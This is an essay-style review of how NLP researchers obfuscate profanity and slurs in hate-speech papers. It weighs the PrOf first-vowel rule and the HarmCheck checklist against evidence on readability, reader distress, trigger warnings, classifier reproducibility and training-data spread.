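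HarmCheck is a checklist for writing a statement on the four steps, which authors can publish alone or add to existing documentation. It has a section for each step, though the "disclaim" section is optional, and another on how the team identified risks and protected researchers and annotators. Authors state, for example, whether a warning comes a page before the first example, whether the examples look different from the main text, and whether they have kept slurs to a minimum. Kirk and colleagues supply completed statements for hate speech, misinformation and stereotypes. They want the checklist to start a discussion rather than serve as a compliance form.

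HarmCheck can cover privacy and annotator welfare, which PrOf can't, but it won't make practice uniform. Two authors could complete it conscientiously and still print the same tweet differently.

Kirk and colleagues also argue that the people who face abuse should guide judgements about what is harmful. They write that white researchers should not decide whether "n\*\*\*a" is offensive. Nozza and Hovy do not report whether anyone who checked PrOf's lists belonged to the groups the slurs target. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they are well-resourced researchers at Western institutions and inevitably have blind spots themselves.

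### Choosing examples without profanity

Authors can also quote only posts that contain no profanity, as the Nepali paper in the survey does. This requires no asterisks, word list or decision about vowels, and it works in every language and script. Readers can understand the examples, and other researchers can test them unchanged.

Nozza and Hovy object that scholars must report hate speech as severe as it is. This objection is strong when authors use examples to show what a dataset is like. If most of the posts contain slurs and the paper quotes only the polite ones, readers will get the wrong impression.

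It is weaker when an author only needs to illustrate a category, because profanity and severity are different things. Nozza and Hovy note that offensive language also occurs outside hate speech. Hate speech can also occur without profanity. Kirk and colleagues invent a reviewer who complains about reading "I want to murder Muslims" in a paper that carried a warning. The sentence contains no profanity, so PrOf would leave it unchanged, yet it is far more hateful than much ordinary swearing.

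An author could answer part of the objection by reporting how many posts in the dataset contain slurs and quoting some that don't. That would keep the quoted posts from misleading readers about the dataset, but it would hardly satisfy Jane, who would see a percentage as another way to avoid showing people the abuse.

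## The evidence on readability, distress and spread

Experiments cannot settle how much abuse scholars are obliged to show their readers, but the case for asterisks also depends on claims that researchers could test, such as that readers can still identify the word and that it upsets them less than the full spelling. Nozza and Hovy tested neither claim. Researchers in psychology, marketing and NLP have run closely related studies, but most left words whole or replaced them entirely, and few looked at words with a letter missing.

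### Recognising the word

Under the first-vowel rule, b\*tch could also be "batch", "botch" or "butch". Under WOAH's middle-letter rule, the same word becomes b\*\*\*h, which fits those three and at least 13 more, including "beach", "birth" and "brush".

These counts exaggerate the difference for a fluent reader, who will hardly think of beaches or benches on reading "shut up, b\*\*\*h". They matter more when the word appears without a sentence around it, as in a table of the words that most influenced a classifier, where "beach" could easily be an entry.

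A reader who has never met the word can't guess it, and the context may rule out "batch" without suggesting anything better. Nozza and Hovy are too pessimistic about looking such words up, at least when only one letter is missing. Some dictionaries accept a wildcard in place of a letter, and searching one for b\*tch would return only a handful of entries. A reader who knows the first-vowel rule can also try the five vowels in turn. Three hidden letters allow 17,576 combinations, which are too many to try by hand, even though very few are words.

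But this arithmetic isn't evidence about readers. For that, Nozza and Hovy rely on their own difficulties as non-native speakers and on a 2004 article by Jean-Marc Dewaele that, judging by its title, is about which language multilinguals swear in. Their difficulties are believable, but arose with papers that hide letters in various ways, so they don't show how well readers would cope with the first-vowel rule alone.

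Stout (2015), in *An Examination of Reader Responses to Grawlixes*, found that readers could connect grawlixes with swear words, even though these strings of symbols contain no letters. Readers can evidently infer much from context, but context probably helps less with a slur they have rarely or never seen.

### Understanding an example and rerunning it

Nozza and Hovy also want other researchers to be able to test the same examples. People can understand d\*mn in a sentence, but software may not recognize it. They cite several studies in which NLP tools ignored obfuscated words or treated them as unknown, which affected tasks such as hate speech detection. Anyone testing a printed example on a classifier should therefore restore the missing letters first. This is usually easy when one vowel is missing, but often requires guessing when three letters are.

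Ye, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Profanity as a cue*, tested the effect of removing a profane word entirely. They had several language models classify English sentences from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, as hateful or not, then repeated the test with one profanity per sentence replaced by a blank mask. Accuracy on the hateful sentences fell for every system, most of all for Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Accuracy on harmless swearing, such as a complaint about a late train, rose sharply, often to nearly perfect. The models had apparently been treating profanity as a sign of hate.

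In a second version, Ye and colleagues replaced the profanity with a tag that identified it as profanity. Accuracy on hateful sentences fell much less, and in some cases rose slightly. The tag resembles the [SLUR] placeholder that Kirk and colleagues recommend, so a placeholder may distort a classifier's overall score less than one would expect. It can still change the result for a particular sentence.

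Part of the loss under the blank mask came from changes in the sentences rather than errors by the models. Ye and colleagues point out that some sentences may no longer be hateful without the profanity. If a paper prints "you are all" followed by a blank, nobody can tell what the right label is.

Ye and colleagues did not test words with a single letter missing, so their results apply more to masks and placeholders than to the first-vowel rule. The language models they tested were also small, mostly with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably read d\*mn as easily as a person does.

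Obfuscating profanity in a paper does little to hinder reproducibility when researchers have the original dataset. To compare two classifiers, they would run them on the thousands of posts in the dataset, which has the original spelling, rather than on the few printed examples. Even for a single example, they can usually find the post by searching for its visible words. Reproducibility is therefore usually a weak reason to hide as little as possible, but it is a good one when there is no dataset to search, perhaps because the team could not share the posts or because the example is a chatbot's reply that nobody released.

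### Whether hiding letters reduces distress

In *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity*, Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce (2011) asked 24 young adults to read words aloud while electrodes on two fingers recorded changes in the skin's electrical resistance, a sign of emotional arousal. The words were f\*ck, c\*nt, "glue" and "drum", and a euphemism for each: "F-WORD", "C-WORD", "G-WORD" and "D-WORD". The experimenters explained the euphemisms beforehand. After each item, the participants indicated whether it referred to a swear word, and they made no mistakes.

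The participants knew what "F-WORD" meant, yet their skin responses were significantly larger to the real swear words than to the euphemisms. Responses to the neutral words "glue" and "drum" did not differ significantly from responses to "G-WORD" and "D-WORD", which suggests that the euphemistic format made no difference by itself. The euphemisms for swear words did not remove the reaction entirely, since responses to them fell, on average, between those to the swear words and those to the neutral items.

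Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce attribute the result to conditioning. People learn to associate the sound of a swear word with unpleasant feelings, until the sound alone can set off the reaction. A euphemism helps because it expresses the same idea with a different sound. They admit they cannot rule out another explanation, that people react less to a euphemism because it shows a wish not to offend.

If they are right about the sound, the experiment is more direct evidence for replacing a whole word than for hiding one vowel. "F-WORD" sounds different from the word it replaces, but a fluent reader who sees d\*mn will say "damn", at least silently. So the more readable the first-vowel rule leaves a word, the less distress it can be expected to spare the reader.

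Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce make one remark that favours asterisks, though only as an aside and without measurements. They suggest that people may also react to the printed shape of a swear word, and that this reaction hardly carries over to altered spellings. Their example is a British clothing brand whose name swaps two letters of f\*ck.

The experiment also differs from reading a paper. The participants had to say the words aloud, with an experimenter listening in the next room, while most people read papers silently. The two swear words were not slurs against the participants' race or religion. A skin response shows arousal, which could be amusement as easily as distress.

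The advantage of a name like "F-WORD" over [SLUR] is that it still identifies the word. Nozza and Hovy themselves write "the n-word". But only a few English words have such familiar names, and someone learning English may not know them.

Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce also recall a December 2010 BBC radio broadcast in which the presenter James Naughtie accidentally turned the politician Jeremy Hunt's surname into c\*nt. It was obviously a slip, and some listeners found it funny, but others wrote in to say they were very offended. This fits Nozza and Hovy's view that it isn't enough for readers to know that a word is only being mentioned.

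Nozza and Hovy cite a study by Stout, a master's thesis that they list as a doctoral dissertation, for the claim that an obfuscated word still conveys a negative emotion. Stout compared messages containing taboo words, grawlixes (strings of symbols that stand in for swearing) or ordinary words, and found no significant difference in how negative or how intense they seemed. Because even the ordinary words did not differ significantly from the taboo words, the study is poor evidence that symbols either preserve hostility or reduce it. The taboo words may have been too mild to bother anyone, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

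The closest evidence on censored swear words such as d\*mn comes from marketing. In *The Power of Profanity*, Lafreniere, Moore and Fisher (2022) analysed Yelp and Amazon reviews and ran four experiments. Readers liked a dishwasher more when a reviewer called it "damn quiet" and less when the reviewer called it "damn loud". These effects were stronger for full swear words and for euphemisms such as "darn" than for censored swear words. Lafreniere and colleagues had predicted this, and they argue that symbols weaken the link to the word's sound and show that the writer is holding back, so readers are less sure how strongly the writer feels.

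If asterisks have the same effect on a quoted threat, they make it seem less hostile. Readers who find such threats upsetting would welcome that. It would also confirm Jane's fear that expurgation hides how bad the abuse is, and count against Nozza and Hovy's claim that their compromise shows hate speech at its full severity. But opinions about dishwashers are weak evidence about distress. Readers of the reviews could also assume that the reviewers had censored themselves, whereas in a research paper the researcher usually adds the asterisk.

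Some weak evidence points the other way. *To Swe\*r or Not To Swear* (Jerónimo, 2025), a master's thesis on social media advertising, found that both full and censored swear words made a brand seem more aggressive and more authentic. Euphemisms suited brands that wanted to appear simple or sophisticated.

Much of the research on taboo words, including Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce's, has used the words in isolation. A University of Illinois news release, *Taboo words’ impact mediated by context, listeners’ likelihood of being offended*, describes work by the university's own scholars suggesting that the effects depend largely, but not entirely, on the context and on how easily a person takes offence. An average for all readers may therefore be a poor guide to how abuse victims and members of the targeted groups react.

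People's responses to taboo words also depend on whether the words are in their first language. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce describe a 2003 study by Catherine Harris and colleagues in which Turkish speakers had stronger skin responses to taboo words in Turkish than in English, their second language. Familiarity with the words had no effect on the responses. Nozza and Hovy also cite this study.

This may help to explain why authors leave profanities in other languages uncensored, but it does not justify the practice. An Italian insult may have little emotional effect on an English-speaking author, but a paper on Italian hate speech will have many Italian readers, who are likely to react most strongly.

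The same finding weakens the case for obfuscating English words. Non-native speakers have the most trouble decoding an English profanity written with asterisks, and they probably react less to seeing it in full, so they would benefit least from the obfuscation.

### What warnings do

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of 12 studies on the effects of warnings. It appeared online in August 2023, a month after Nozza and Hovy's paper. The table shows its main results. The number of studies behind each result comes from *Caution*, a summary for general readers by the Association for Psychological Science.

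| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | Increased |
| Distress, fear or anxiety after seeing it | 9 | No effect |
| Avoidance of the material | 5 | No effect, or more engagement in some circumstances |
| Understanding of written material | 3 | No effect |

These results apply to research papers only by analogy. In The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, three suicide prevention researchers explain that the meta-analysis covered only warnings that the material might stir up memories or emotions from past experiences. It excluded general notices, such as age ratings for films. Nozza and Hovy's warning, which mentions examples that "some readers may find offensive", is closer to an age rating. The participants in the meta-analysis's studies were mostly adults in Western countries, and the experimenters usually measured their reactions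 immediately, in a single session.

Still, nothing in the meta-analysis suggests that a warning makes a slur less unpleasant to read, so an author who prints words in full has little evidence that a warning will soften them.

A warning can also serve to give readers a choice, even if it does not reduce distress. The results on avoidance suggest that few people choose to avoid the material, although many expect to. In the survey *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students believed a warning would lead them to avoid the material, while 22% thought it would draw them towards it.

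Experiments may underestimate how many people would turn away from swear words, because those people may never volunteer. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce told their participants that they would see swear words and offered them the chance to withdraw. Nobody withdrew, probably because the adverts for the study had already carried a warning.

A warning also gives readers a more useful choice if it includes the page number of the examples, because they can then skip one table instead of the whole paper. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Bridgland still uses warnings in class but tells students that a warning won't change how the material makes them feel.

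### Spread through the web and training data

Nozza and Hovy do not measure how many of the slurs in training data come from research papers, or whether these affect a model's behaviour.

The number of swear words in NLP papers is probably tiny compared with the number on the rest of the web. Lafreniere and colleagues cite an estimate that 7.7% of Twitter posts contain at least one swear word. At that rate, about 2,000 tweets contain as many as the 150 hidden words in Nozza and Hovy's survey table. The comparison is rough, since slurs are rarer than ordinary swearing and a developer may give research papers extra weight in training. But only a very large correction would make the papers an important source.

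Hate speech researchers also publish far more abuse in their datasets than in their papers. Niederreiter and Gromann (2025), in *Word-Level Detection of Code-Mixed Hate Speech with Multilingual Domain Transfer*, studied German and English, including rap lyrics that mix the two. They published their five datasets online, with 1,535 hateful sentences in total. Replacing the vowels in the few examples in their paper would barely reduce the amount of abuse they put online.

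An asterisk also probably does not keep a word out of a model's vocabulary. The public list that Nozza and Hovy released already pairs the asterisked and plain spellings. A language model can presumably learn the same pairs from context, and a common standard would make this easier because every paper would use the same string for a given word.

Asterisks could have the opposite of their intended effect. Some developers clean their training data with lists of banned words. A simple filter like this would discard a page with a slur spelled out but might keep the same page with one vowel hidden, just as it would miss the disguised spellings on social media.

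### Citations and use since 2023

Researchers can cite Nozza and Hovy's paper without adopting its rule or software. Niederreiter and Gromann, for example, cite it twice in their introduction, for the harm that offensive content can do and for the need for robust and multilingual detection methods. They print profanities in full, below a warning at the start of the introduction. To build their datasets, they started from three other collections of offensive words, not from PrOf.

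Ye and colleagues also print profanities in full under a warning, and do not cite Nozza and Hovy's paper. Two papers are too few to show how common either practice is. A citation count would not show how many authors follow the first-vowel rule either, because d\*mn looks the same whether PrOf produced it or the author typed it.
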